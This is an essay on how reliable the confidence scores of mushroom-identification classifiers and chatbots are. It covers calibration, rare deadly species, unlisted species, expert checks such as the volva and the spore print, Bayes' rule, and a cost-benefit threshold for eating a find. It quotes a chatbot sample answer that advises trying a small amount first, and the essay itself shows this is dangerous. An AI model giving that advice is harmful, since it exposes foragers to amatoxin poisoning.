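Many networks are not overconfident, at least on familiar kinds of picture. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six network designs on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. The three newest were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time, but its ECE was 0.094, mostly because its scores were too low. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.016. An older design, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE before scaling, at 0.038.

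Underconfidence would be safer than overconfidence in a mushroom app, but the finding may not apply to specialised subjects. When Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the designs to medical images, such as skin lesions and chest X-rays, the newer designs lost some of their advantage. On deliberately degraded skin images, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, for both new and old designs. They suggest that the good calibration on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures.

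It is unclear which of these cases a mushroom classifier resembles more. The best network in *FungiTastic* used BEiT, one of the three newer designs, and the photographs in *FungiTastic* are ordinary outdoor pictures like many on the web. But telling a death cap from its look-alikes depends on small details, as diagnosis does, and some species have very few photographs.

Temperature scaling can fail when users' photographs differ from the ones used to choose the temperature, which is called distribution shift. On mildly degraded ImageNet pictures, it still helped the newer networks. On badly degraded ones, it raised the ECE of one of those networks, EVA, above its unadjusted level, by 0.034 at the highest level of degradation. EVA's unadjusted scores were too low on clear pictures, so temperature scaling raised them, which left them too high on badly degraded ones. An app maker who tunes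 the scores on sharp photographs from an atlas could have the same problem with pictures that foragers take at dusk.

Roschewitz and colleagues studied more realistic shifts with 420 networks and eight tasks, including wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. Networks adapted from foundation models, which are already trained on very broad collections of images, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. Averaging several networks also helped. But methods that improved calibration on unfamiliar pictures often made it worse on familiar ones, so a maker has to decide which kind matters more.

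### Rare deadly species

Confidence scores can be accurate on average but very wrong for one species. Suppose a test has 10,000 photographs, 50 of them of death caps, and the app gives every answer a score of about 0.90. It correctly identifies about 90% of the other mushrooms but only 20 of the 50 death caps, or 40%, so its score for death caps is 50 percentage points too high. Because the app is right about 8,975 photographs overall, or 89.75%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.0025, which would appear almost perfect in any published table.

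*Socrates Loss* (2026) describes classwise expected calibration error (ECE), a measure meant to expose such cases by averaging the error over classes, with equal weight for each. But in a set of 2,800 species, the death cap would still count for only one part in 2,800, so a forager would need to see the error for the death cap alone.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score doesn't measure how dangerous the errors are. If an app identifies 1,000 mushrooms as field mushrooms with a score of 0.97 and is right about 970, that score is perfectly calibrated. The other 30 could be horse mushrooms, which are edible, or destroying angels, which are deadly, and the calibration would be the same.

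Scores tend to be less trustworthy when most of the training pictures come from a few classes. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that this imbalance substantially worsened calibration on a standard image set. A network trained mostly on common species may mistake rare ones for them. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) treats this mistake as riskier than the reverse and measures it with a "false head rate", the share of photographs of rare classes that a classifier assigns to common ones. For mushrooms, the rate would matter most where a rare poisonous species resembles a common edible one.

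Not all networks show this effect. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) compared four networks that identify birds by their calls, and only two seemed prone to overconfidence on rare species. For the other two, the measured error was lower for species with fewer recordings, though calibration is hard to judge from a handful of recordings.

High confidence scores for rare classes don't by themselves show that a network identifies those classes reliably. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a network that recognises British wildlife. Its average confidence score is between 0.95 and 0.99 for each of its 31 classes, including the rarest. The paper warns that these scores don't measure correctness. They also come from the project's entire labelled collection, which presumably includes the network's training pictures.

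Correcting each species separately requires spare labelled photographs of each one, which rare species lack. Guo and colleagues tried more flexible corrections on the 200 birds, with about 14 spare photographs per species. Adjusting each species separately gave an ECE of 3.0%, worse than the 1.85% from a single temperature. An even more flexible correction fitted peculiarities of the spare photographs and raised the ECE to 21.13%. A maker who wants trustworthy scores for a rare deadly species probably has to collect more photographs of it. The scores would still need correcting for how common each species is where the user is picking.

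### Species that are not on the list

A standard classifier's scores add up to 1 even if the mushroom is not on its list. If the network in the first table receives a photograph of a funeral bell, the highest of its three scores will be at least a third and may well be close to 1.

Recognising that a photograph shows something outside the list is called open-set recognition. *FungiTastic* tests this with photographs from 2023 of species absent from the training data. It checks whether a low top score can identify such species. It also tries the highest logit, which keeps the information about overall fit that softmax discards, and the distance between the photograph's embedding and the nearest species prototype. It applies each method to BEiT, trained on the mushrooms, and to DINOv2, a general vision network with only a simple final layer added.

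| Method | BEiT: AUC | BEiT: unlisted species caught | DINOv2: AUC | DINOv2: unlisted species caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 79.8% | 25.3% | 82.4% | 32.5% |
| Highest logit | 83.9% | 27.7% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Distance to nearest species | 73.9% | 23.2% | 69.2% | 12.1% |

AUC is the chance that a random photograph of a listed species gets a higher score than a random photograph of an unlisted one. Guessing would give 50%. The other columns show how many photographs of unlisted species each method rejects while accepting 95% of the photographs of listed species. This reading assumes that the researchers treated listed species as the positive class, which is the usual convention but isn't stated in the paper.

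On that reading, the best mushroom network, when judged by its softmax score, accepts about three in four photographs of species it was not trained on, and the most successful method in the table still accepts 63%. With a stricter threshold, the app would reject more of these photographs, but it would also refuse to name more of the mushrooms it does know.

The longer the list of species, the less often a find will belong to an unlisted one. Only about 3% of the finds in the Danish test belonged to unlisted species, because the training data covered more than 2,800. Users of an app with 210 species would find unlisted ones much more often.

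### Young, damaged and half-hidden mushrooms

A score also doesn't show whether something important is missing from the photograph. If leaves cover the base of the stem, a standard network calculates its scores from the visible pixels and gives no separate signal that the base is hidden. It could learn to give such pictures lower scores if its training set included enough of them, along with cases in which the hidden part changed the answer. A network trained mainly on clear pictures of mature mushrooms is unlikely to have learned this.

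In the test of 12 tools, apps and chatbots made more mistakes on button-stage, cleaned and half-hidden mushrooms. It is less certain whether their confidence scores fall along with their accuracy, and the nearest evidence comes from other subjects. In the ImageNet experiments by Hekler and colleagues, damaging the pictures generally raised the networks' confidence relative to their accuracy. The older networks were already overconfident and became extremely so.

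Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a more dramatic case with photographs of food. He had two models small enough to run on a home computer choose among four dishes for each photograph. One of them, Qwen2-VL, named 99% of the dishes correctly in the original photographs. After he severely darkened the photographs and added noise, it got 22% right, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, yet its average stated confidence was still 0.87. The result shows that a model can lose nearly all the useful evidence without lowering its stated confidence, although artificial darkness is not the same as a missing stem base.

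### When a chatbot states its confidence

A general chatbot is not tied to a fixed list, so it has some chance of avoiding a forced choice. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues told several models to pick one of 1,000 categories for each picture. When none of the categories fitted, GPT-4o gave a name from outside the list in 16.4% of cases, compared with 5.3% over all pictures, so it usually still chose a category that didn't fit. A user who asks "Is this a chanterelle or a webcap?" may likewise be given one of the two when the mushroom is neither.

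Chatbots don't normally display a confidence score, so a user or researcher has to ask for one, for example by telling the model to add a number from 0 to 100 after its answer. The model generates this number as it does the rest of its text, by choosing likely next words, so the number may not match any probability inside the network. Some prompts call for two numbers, one for how well the model could see the picture and one for its reasoning.

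The confidence scores that language models state are often too high. Ferdous summarises earlier work in which the models mostly gave figures between 80 and 100. Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on damaged pictures and found them overconfident throughout, with larger errors as the damage increased. These models are several generations old, and the chatbots used in 2026 may do better.

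In Ferdous's own experiment, Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, from clear pictures to severe blur. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of five trial attempts. He also recorded the probabilities that the models assigned to the words of their answers, which users of commercial chatbots usually can't see. He concludes that these probabilities are a far better guide to mistakes than the stated confidence.

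The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Qwen2-VL made only one mistake on the 100 undamaged pictures, so the AUC of 0.92 for its internal confidence depends on where that one answer ranked. The pictures with severe glare allow a better comparison because the model made 13 mistakes on them. Its internal confidence had an AUC of 0.91 there, and its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.69. In severe darkness, where it made 78 mistakes, the AUCs were 0.62 and 0.68, so neither measure was much use. The evidence that the stated confidence hardly varies is stronger because it comes from all 1,900 of the model's answers. However, Ferdous used only one wording of the request, and another might have produced more varied numbers.

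Developers can train a model to state confidence scores that better match its accuracy. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes one method, which adds a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of mushroom but always states 0.9, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states 0.6, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the lowest it can get. VL-Calibration's own method trains separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning. To judge how much an answer depends on the picture, it compares the model's output for the original with its output for an altered copy.

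This training may not fix a deeper fault, which is that a model's stated confidence may not depend on what it has just written about the picture. If the model writes that it can't see the gills, its vision score, meaning its confidence in what it saw, should drop. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that changing parts of the written analysis made almost no difference to the vision score of an ordinary model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. After VL-Calibration training, the share was 70% to 79%. The scores could still be accurate on average, since the model might base them directly on the picture. But a careful-looking description of cap, gills and stem is no evidence that the percentage below it is based on that description.

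Many chatbots express doubt in words instead. A sample answer in *NoteVQA* (2026), a collection of questions that people asked online, warns that photographs are not reliable enough for deciding whether to eat a mushroom, and names the death cap and the destroying angel. This is good advice for every wild mushroom, so if a chatbot adds it to every answer, users can't tell from it which identifications are doubtful. The answer also suggests trying a small amount first to check for individual reactions, which would not reveal amatoxins in time.

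### Asking the same question several times

Chatbots usually include some randomness in their answers, so a user can send the same photograph ten times and count how often each name appears. If seven answers are "chanterelle", the agreement rate is 0.7, which can serve as a confidence score without the model having to output one.

It is uncertain whether repeated sampling gives a better estimate of confidence than asking the model for a number. Ferdous cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that for language models trained on human feedback, the confidence a model states could be better calibrated than estimates from repeated sampling. That study is old, and there seem to be no comparable tests on mushroom photographs.

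Agreement among the ten answers is also weak evidence that they are correct, because they all come from the same network and the same photograph. If a splendid webcap looks like a chanterelle from that angle, the model may well answer "chanterelle" every time, giving an agreement rate of 1. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that the model's answer is unstable.

Asking different chatbots could help, because their networks were trained differently and Roschewitz and colleagues found gains from averaging several networks. But Quesma's results for fool's funnel suggest that different networks can share a weakness, so two chatbots that agree on an edible species may be making the same mistake.

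## What experts use that a photograph leaves out

Unlike a classifier that receives one photograph, an experienced forager can dig up the mushroom, cut it, smell it or collect its spores, and usually knows which species grow nearby at that time of year. In *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*, Claypool (2024) writes that a picture of the top of a cap will almost never be enough to identify a species confidently. Claypool works for Public Citizen, which campaigns on this subject, and he argues from experience without testing the claim. For the death cap, though, descriptions from museums and conservation bodies support him.

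### Examining a white-capped mushroom

Suppose someone finds a white-capped mushroom in grass near a few trees and hopes it is a field mushroom, a popular edible species. The cap's colour does little to rule out a poisonous one. A death cap is usually olive, greenish or yellowish brown, but according to the *Amanita phalloides* page on MykoWeb, a website about Californian mushrooms, sunlight can fade it to buff and there is a rare white form. Destroying angels are naturally white.

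The forager first digs up the whole mushroom to look at its base. A young *Amanita* grows inside a skin that tears as the stem lengthens. In the death cap and the destroying angels, the lower part of this skin stays around the base of the stem as a loose sac called the volva. *Mycological rationality* (Kaaronen, 2020) includes photographs of a young destroying angel that looked much like a shop mushroom until Kaaronen dug it up and exposed the bulb at its base.

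A field mushroom has no sac, so finding one is strong evidence against it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence for it. The Missouri Department of Conservation warns that the sac often sits just below the soil surface, and according to MykoWeb it may stay in the ground when someone pulls the mushroom up. If foragers overlooked the sac on one death cap in five (an invented figure), seeing no sac would raise the odds of a field mushroom over a death cap by at most a factor of five.

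A photograph of a mushroom standing in the grass usually can't show the sac at the base of the stem, though a photograph of the excavated base would. In the death caps pictured in the Beaty Biodiversity Museum's *Amanita phalloides*, the sac is entirely underground. *FungiTastic* outlines the cap, gills, pores, ring and stem in photographs of six genera, including *Amanita*, but does not mark the sac as a separate part.

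Very young specimens also need to be cut open. An *Amanita* starts out egg-shaped and can look like a small puffball. Slicing it from top to bottom reveals the developing gills, whereas a young edible puffball is white and solid throughout. William Hickman's app identified his mushrooms as giant puffballs, and cutting them open might have kept him out of hospital.

Next the forager turns the mushroom over to check the gills. According to the Missouri Department of Conservation's *Destroying Angel*, a field mushroom's gills are pink and later turn brown, while a destroying angel's are white. The Woodland Trust, a British conservation charity, says a death cap's gills also start pure white but can become cream or even slightly pink with age. Dark brown gills are therefore strong evidence against a death cap, but faintly pink ones are not. A photograph from below would be enough for this check,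 although a phone's automatic colour correction can add or remove a slight pink tinge.

The Missouri department tells beginners to avoid all parasol-shaped mushrooms with white gills because rain or other disturbance can destroy an *Amanita*'s ring and bulb, and a beginner who relied on those features could fail to recognize it. The rule also excludes some good edible species.

Cutting the flesh and watching for a change of colour helps to tell a field mushroom from the yellow stainer, a relative that causes vomiting and cramps. The yellow stainer's flesh turns bright yellow when someone cuts the base of the stem. The test does little to separate a field mushroom from a death cap. Claypool adds that the speed of a colour change can help to identify a mushroom, so a short video would record more than a single picture.

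A camera can't record smell. An old death cap smells sickly sweet and rancid, but at the button stage it has almost no odour, according to the Woodland Trust, so the absence of a bad smell doesn't mean a young specimen is safe. Some other species have a more distinctive smell, such as the curry milk-cap, which smells of curry. A user could describe the smell to a chatbot, but the answer would depend on the user's sense of smell and choice of words.

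The most useful check for telling a field mushroom from a death cap or destroying angel is the spore print. The forager cuts off the stem, lays the cap on paper with the gills facing down, and covers it. Over several hours the falling spores leave a deposit, which is dark brown for a field mushroom and white for the other two. White spores barely show on white paper, so many foragers use a sheet that is half black. An app could use a photograph of the finished print, but the user has to wait for the print to form. The method also needs a fairly mature cap, because buttons drop few or no spores.

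A check that works for one pair of species can fail for another. BfR's *Mushroom poisoning* (2025), from Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, says that people often confuse both russulas and field mushrooms with the death cap. Many russulas have white spore prints like the death cap's, so a print would not separate those. A straw mushroom has a sac, as the death cap does, but its print is pink. The poisonous yellow stainer has a dark brown print like the field mushroom's, so a dark print rules out a death cap but does not show that the mushroom is edible.

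Finally, the forager looks at the mushroom's surroundings. Death caps grow in association with tree roots. In Germany they appear from July to October, mainly in deciduous forests but also in parks, according to BfR. Field mushrooms typically grow in open grassland, so a find far from any tree is more likely to be a field mushroom, but a lawn beside an oak could have either. Phones usually store the date and place of a photograph, and a wide shot would show the trees, so an app could get much of this information without an expert.

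The sac at the base of the stem and the spore print are evidence about the individual mushroom. The season, place and nearby trees mainly help experts estimate the base rate, which is how common a species is among the mushrooms a person would pick there at that time. Another photograph or a spore print can supply a missing observation about the mushroom. But examining one mushroom more closely won't reveal the base rate, because that depends on what else grows there and what the forager tends to pick.

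### The error floor of a photograph

Some errors remain however good the classifier is. Suppose a field mushroom and a white death cap look identical when photographed from directly above. A classifier calculates its scores from the pixels, so it gives both mushrooms the same scores and the same name. A chatbot with some randomness might vary its answer, but the variation would be unrelated to the species.

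If 80 of every 100 mushrooms that produce this picture are field mushrooms and 20 are death caps, the most accurate policy is to answer "field mushroom" every time, which is wrong 20 times. Answering "death cap" every time would avoid all false-edible errors but would be wrong 80 times. For any photograph *x*, the lowest possible error rate is

lowest error = 1 − P(most probable species | *x*)

Statisticians call the average of this floor over all photographs the Bayes error. More training pictures or a larger network can bring a classifier closer to the floor but not below it. To get below it, the classifier needs further information that differs between the species, such as a second photograph showing the base of the stem.

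The floor also depends on the base rate. If only two of the 100 mushrooms were death caps, the floor would be 2%, which a classifier could reach by always answering "field mushroom". Both of its errors could be fatal.

Few species look identical in every picture, so in practice the lowest achievable error rate depends on how often their appearances overlap. Kaaronen writes that distinguishing similar species can be nearly impossible without a microscope. If so, some errors would be unavoidable for some pairs, even with sharp pictures from every side or for an expert holding the specimen without a microscope.

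A model's high error rate doesn't prove that the lowest error rate possible from photographs is also high. The chatbots in Quesma's test gave fool's funnel an edible name in almost half their answers, but a better model might use details in the same photographs that they missed. Researchers could set an upper limit on the lowest possible rate by asking specialists to identify mushrooms from photographs alone and checking their answers against DNA. *FungiTastic*'s DNA-labelled test set, with 2,041 finds from 725 species, would suit this. A network might still do better than the specialists by using details they overlook.

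### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest with odds, here the number of edible mushrooms for each deadly one:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the mushroom is edible than if it is deadly.

The figures in this example are assumptions. An app labels 12% of deadly mushrooms edible, about the same rate as the best chatbots in Quesma's test, and labels 90% of edible mushrooms edible. The likelihood ratio of an "edible" verdict is therefore 0.90 / 0.12 = 7.5. The table applies this app to 10,000 finds (mushrooms that a forager considers picking) in each of two places. Deadly mushrooms make up 2% of the finds in one place and 20% in the other, and the rest are edible.

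| | 2% deadly | 20% deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly finds | 200 | 2,000 |
| Deadly finds called edible | 24 | 240 |
| Edible finds | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Edible finds called edible | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| **Chance that a find called edible is deadly** | **about 1 in 370** | **1 in 31** |

The app works equally well in both places, but a mushroom it calls "edible" is about 12 times as likely to be deadly in the second. Calculating with odds gives the same result. The second place has four edible finds for each deadly one, and an "edible" verdict multiplies those odds by 7.5. That gives 30 edible finds for each deadly one, or one deadly mushroom in 31.

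A forager rarely knows the right base rate. It depends on the person as well as the place, because someone who considers every white mushroom will encounter more death caps than someone who first checks for brown gills. A forager can't simply take the rate from a laboratory survey either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Graphitized Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes Combined with Orbitrap High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry*, found toxins in ten of 45 wild mushrooms (22%) from Guizhou, China. But they chose areas with many poisonings, and their samples included suspected death caps, so an ordinary forager's base rate there could be much lower.

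Suppose the forager in the second location takes a spore print. Assume the forager would read the print as dark for 99% of edible mushrooms and, through a mix-up or a misreading, for 0.1% of deadly ones. A dark print then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. It raises the odds that the mushroom is edible from 30 to 1 to 29,700 to 1, so the chance that it is deadly is about 1 in 30,000. Whether that is low enough depends on what the forager stands to lose.

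A white spore print would instead raise the chance that the mushroom is poisonous from about 3% to 77%, despite the app's "edible" verdict. This calculation uses the same figures and assumes the print has only two possible results.

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the print's errors are independent of the app's, meaning that deadly mushrooms the app calls edible are no more likely than other deadly mushrooms to give a print that the forager reads as dark. This may not be true. A forager who has just read "field mushroom" in the app might see brown in a faint print. Someone with a mixed basket could photograph a field mushroom, take a print from it, and then eat a death cap picked beside it, so that both checks fail together. If such problems caused foragers to read 2% of prints as dark, rather than 0.1%, among deadly mushrooms the app calls edible, the likelihood ratio would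 fall to about 50 and the risk would be about 1 in 1,500.

A second photograph from the same angle would help much less than a spore print, because whatever caused the app's first error would probably cause it again.

### How much habitat and date improve a classifier

Researchers have tested what happens when a classifier also receives some of the facts that an expert would note on the spot. Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2021), in *Danish Fungi 2020*, used the month, the habitat and the substrate, meaning the material on which the mushroom grew, such as soil or dead wood. Volunteers had recorded these for nearly every photograph. The researchers did not retrain the network. They adjusted its scores with a form of Bayes' rule:

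new score ∝ score from the photograph × (share of the species in that habitat / share of the species overall)

The symbol ∝, meaning "proportional to", is used because the scores must still be rescaled to add up to 1. If a species makes up 1% of all recorded finds but 3% of those in pasture, finding the mushroom in pasture triples that species' score before rescaling. To combine several facts, such as habitat and month, the method multiplies their ratios as if the facts were independent.

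The method assumes that a species looks the same in every habitat and month. Picek and colleagues admit that this is not always true, since the surroundings affect both the mushroom and the background of the picture, but the results still improved. The table gives the gain in accuracy in percentage points for two networks in that experiment and for a third in *FungiTastic*, which used a similar method on six genera with many look-alikes.

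| Added information | Larger network, 2021 | Smaller network, 2021 | Later test, six genera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat | +1.50 | +1.94 | +2.3 |
| Substrate | +1.13 | +1.39 | +1.2 |
| Month | +0.95 | +1.23 | +0.9 |
| All three | +2.95 | +3.81 | +3.6 |

The larger network identified 80.45% of specimens correctly from photographs alone, and adding the three facts removed about 15% of its errors. In the later test, the facts raised the macro F1 score, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, by 7.5 points, about twice the gain in accuracy. Rare species therefore seem to benefit more.

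These gains are modest, perhaps because many photographs already show grass, leaves or wood behind the mushroom. The recorded facts are also coarse, and a death cap and a field mushroom on the same park lawn in September would share all three. Both experiments measured how often the network named the right species but did not count how often it mistook a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the extra information prevented.

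The adjustment also uses base rates from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, which reflect what its volunteers chose to photograph. People foraging for food find a different mix of species. An app maker could apply the same formula for foragers, but would first need to know how common each species is among their finds.

The atlas checks its human contributors in a similar way. When a user submits a name for a find, the atlas calculates a reliability score from 1 to 100, based on how rare the species is, where and when it usually grows, and how often that user has been right before. Other users can raise the score by agreeing. The atlas accepts the name once the score reaches 80, though a small group of specialists can overrule it.

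Many later competition entries used such data. In *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, Picek, Šulc and Matas describe four teams, all of which combined photographs with facts about the find. They don't report how much of each team's performance came from those facts.

Extra information can also make a classifier worse. In *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification*, Tam, Gustineli and Miyaguchi (2025) built a classifier for rare species. Its five guesses included the right name for 43.1% of the finds in the final test. This fell to 38.4% when they added text containing facts about each find and a caption for its picture. They suspect that uninformative entries, such as the district and the country code, caused the drop.

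The captions may have contributed too, because a language model wrote them from the same photographs and so could not describe a smell or a buried sac. In *FungiTastic*, combining a classifier that used only these captions with one that used the photographs raised accuracy from 67.3% to 67.7% on the six genera, but lowered it from 70.2% to 69.0% on the full set. These captions can draw attention to details that the network missed, but they add no new observations.

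None of these experiments directly tests whether an expert knows something that a classifier doesn't. Researchers could test this by collecting mushrooms that a classifier scores identically and seeing whether an expert can still tell the poisonous ones from the edible ones. If so, the expert would be using information that the scores lack. The tests of apps in Victoria and of chatbots by Quesma can't settle this, because they used expert identifications as the correct answers. The gains from habitat and month are indirect evidence that experts have such information, but they don't measure the benefit of digging, smelling or taking spore prints, which ought to matter more for this pair of species.

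### The limits of human skill

Most people could not carry out the expert's examination. In the German survey *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, 747 laypeople named only 16.7% of the species they saw, even though the genus also counted as a correct answer. About a quarter could not name any. The participants had only photographs, as an app does, and the researchers suggest that they might have done better with real specimens.

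When participants in the German test gave a verdict on a poisonous or inedible mushroom, they called it edible about 29% of the time. The best chatbots' rate was lower, at 12%, but the two tests used different species and the German figure includes mushrooms that merely taste bad. The participants often said they didn't know, however. They were right in 36% of all cases and in 73% of the cases where they gave a verdict, which implies that they gave one only about half the time.

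In the survey, 67.9% of participants were wrong or unsure about the death cap. That figure includes people who said they didn't know, so the results don't support the discussion section's claim that about two-thirds judged it edible. Experience of collecting mushrooms was the main predictor of identification skill, but all the predictors together explained only 8.9% of the differences between participants. Having picked mushrooms before is therefore weak evidence that someone can identify them.

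Experienced foragers protect themselves largely by leaving mushrooms alone. Kaaronen surveyed 894 Finnish foragers with an average of 25 years' experience. When asked for their rules of safe foraging, 525 said to pick only mushrooms they could identify. On a separate question about telling edible from poisonous species, 112 said they avoided white mushrooms or took extra care with them because of the destroying angel. Many of them would have left the white-capped mushroom in the grass without examining it.

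Most of these foragers look for fewer than five species on a trip, so they don't have to name every mushroom they find, which users expect an app to do. Some keep specimens whole until they prepare them, so they can check them again at home. Another 25 rejected the idea that any rule of thumb could separate edible from poisonous mushrooms, and one advised never trusting a single cue.

This caution seems to work. More than 40% of Finnish adults go mushroom picking each year, yet only nine people in Finland died of mushroom poisoning between 1969 and 2017. However, the survey relied on what members of online foraging groups said they did, and didn't test whether they could identify mushrooms correctly. Deaths may be rare more because pickers favor a few distinctive species than because they are skilled.

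BfR warns that even experienced collectors can confuse poisonous and edible species, though it doesn't say how often. It advises people who are unsure to consult a mushroom adviser. In Guizhou, Zhang and colleagues found amatoxins in samples that did not look like *Amanita*, and they conclude that identifying a mushroom by its form alone risks error. A chemical test can detect a toxin that someone would have no reason to suspect even after examining the mushroom carefully by eye.

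Knowledge that is reliable in one region can be wrong in another. A forager who learned in Germany that death caps grow from July to October would be badly prepared for Northern California, where the recent outbreak lasted from November to March. Finnish foragers told Kaaronen that boletes, which have pores instead of gills, won't kill you, though one forager limited the rule to "my areas". Kaaronen notes that some mildly poisonous boletes grow in parts of southern Finland.

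Regions also differ in which mushrooms they count as food. Finnish foragers look for the false morel in recently logged forests, and Kaaronen lists it among their most valued mushrooms. The German survey classes the same species as toxic. Both can be right, because Finnish cooks boil it first to remove most of its poison. Someone who identified the mushroom correctly but didn't know how to prepare it would still be in danger.

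Moving to a new country creates a similar problem. In British Columbia, the death cap is an introduced species that grows in towns near imported trees, and the Beaty Biodiversity Museum warns people not to mistake it for the edible straw mushroom. Someone who learned to pick straw mushrooms in Asia could pick a death cap because it has the familiar shape and the expected sac at the base.

Specialists sometimes have to correct their knowledge of which species grow in a region. They used to count *Amanita virosa*, the destroying angel that Finnish foragers fear, among the close look-alikes of Missouri's white species. DNA testing has since shown that it doesn't occur in the United States, according to the Missouri Department of Conservation. The correction makes little difference to foragers, since the American destroying angels are also deadly.

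Claypool reports that in the Victorian test, some apps identified poisonous Australian mushrooms as similar-looking edible species from North America. An app that took the user's location into account could have scored those species much lower.

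## How sure one must be before eating

Under ordinary assumptions about the value of a meal and a life, a forager should eat a mushroom only if the chance that it is deadly is below about 1 in 75,000. Other reasonable assumptions change this figure, but nearly all of them require far more certainty than any app or chatbot has shown in tests.

### The action threshold

Suppose a safe meal is worth *B* dollars, a poisonous one costs *L* dollars, and the probability of poison is *p*. Leaving the mushroom in the grass gains and loses nothing. Eating it brings, on average,

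(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

which is above zero only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of poison below which eating has the better expected outcome. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1 in 100.

We can value the meal at $20, which is fairly generous because it covers only the extra pleasure compared with what the forager would otherwise have eaten, such as mushrooms from a shop. For the loss, US regulators have a standard figure called the value of a statistical life. In an example from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central value as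 $14.1 million.

About 10% of the patients in the Northern California outbreak died, so the expected loss from eating a death cap is about $1.4 million. Rounding up to $1.5 million allows a little for the survivors' illness and liver transplants. The threshold is therefore 20 / 1,500,020, or about 1 in 75,000. Sharing the dish among four people multiplies both the gain and the loss by four, so it doesn't change the threshold.

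Milder poisons have a much higher threshold. Kearsley values a year in full health at $726,000, or about $2,000 a day. If a yellow stainer ruins two days completely, the loss is about $4,000 and the threshold is 1 in 200. When a mushroom could be any of several poisonous species, the forager has to add up the expected losses. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a yellow stainer costs $4 on average, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a destroying angel costs $15. Together they nearly cancel out the meal's $20 value, and most of the expected loss comes from the less likely species.

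### Changing the assumptions

Of the two numbers used to calculate the loss, the value of a statistical life varies less. Kearsley gives a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets it at $14.2 million, almost the same as the health department's central value.

The chance of death is less certain. By 22 May 2026 the California Department of Public Health (2026) had counted 50 cases and four deaths in the outbreak, which lowers the death rate to 8%. *Liver Transplantation for Acute Liver Failure due to Mushroom Poisoning* cites a range of 4.8% to 34.5%. Dimitrova and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 studies that found a pooled rate of about 2.87%. *Serum metabolomics identifies novel prognostic biomarkers in amanita poisoning* reports that 788 of 38,676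 recorded patients in China died between 2010 and 2020, or 2.0%, which is low because the count includes milder poisons. All these rates come from people ill enough to be recorded, and may overstate the danger to someone who eats only a little.

The table shows how the threshold moves. Apart from the first two rows, it leaves out the harm to survivors.

| Assumptions | Expected loss | Eat only if the risk is below |
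|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.5 million | 1 in 75,000 |
| Meal worth $200 | $1.5 million | 1 in 7,500 |
| Lowest official value of a life, 10% die | $660,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Central value, 2.87% die | $405,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Highest value, 34.5% die | $7.4 million | 1 in 370,000 |
| Lowest value, 2.0% die, meal worth $200 | $134,000 | 1 in 670 |

Every assumption in the last row favours eating. The imaginary app described earlier would still fail, because even in the safer of the two places, 1 in 370 of the mushrooms it called edible was deadly.

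### Putting a price on death

The EPA stresses that its figure describes how people trade money against very small risks, not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The threshold involves a very small risk, since a 1 in 75,000 chance of eating a death cap, with a 10% chance of dying from it, is a 1 in 750,000 chance of death. Many people would still object that no meal is worth any chance of dying, or that it is wrong to put a price on a life.

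Someone who considered death infinitely bad would have a risk threshold of zero. They could not eat shop mushrooms, because a grower or packer might have made a mistake, or drive to the forest, because they might crash.

The argument also works without money, because only the ratio of the loss to the gain matters. Anyone who dislikes the dollar figures can ask how many good mushroom meals they would give up to avoid one death cap poisoning. The threshold of 1 in 75,000 corresponds to 75,000 meals, or three a day for 68 years. A person who would give up only 7,500 can accept ten times the risk. This comparison would still be available if the official dollar figures fell out of use. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* describes decades of broad agreement among US agencies on valuing risks to life in dollars, and warns that the agreement is now in danger.

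The objection has some merit for large risks. If one "edible" verdict in 31 is wrong, the eater has about a 1 in 300 chance of dying, and people would probably want far more than 1,000 times the payment they would accept for a risk of 1 in 300,000. Accounting for this would make eating even less sensible. A parent cooking for a child has another reason to be stricter, because the parent can't rely on what the child would be willing to pay.

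### How much testing it would take

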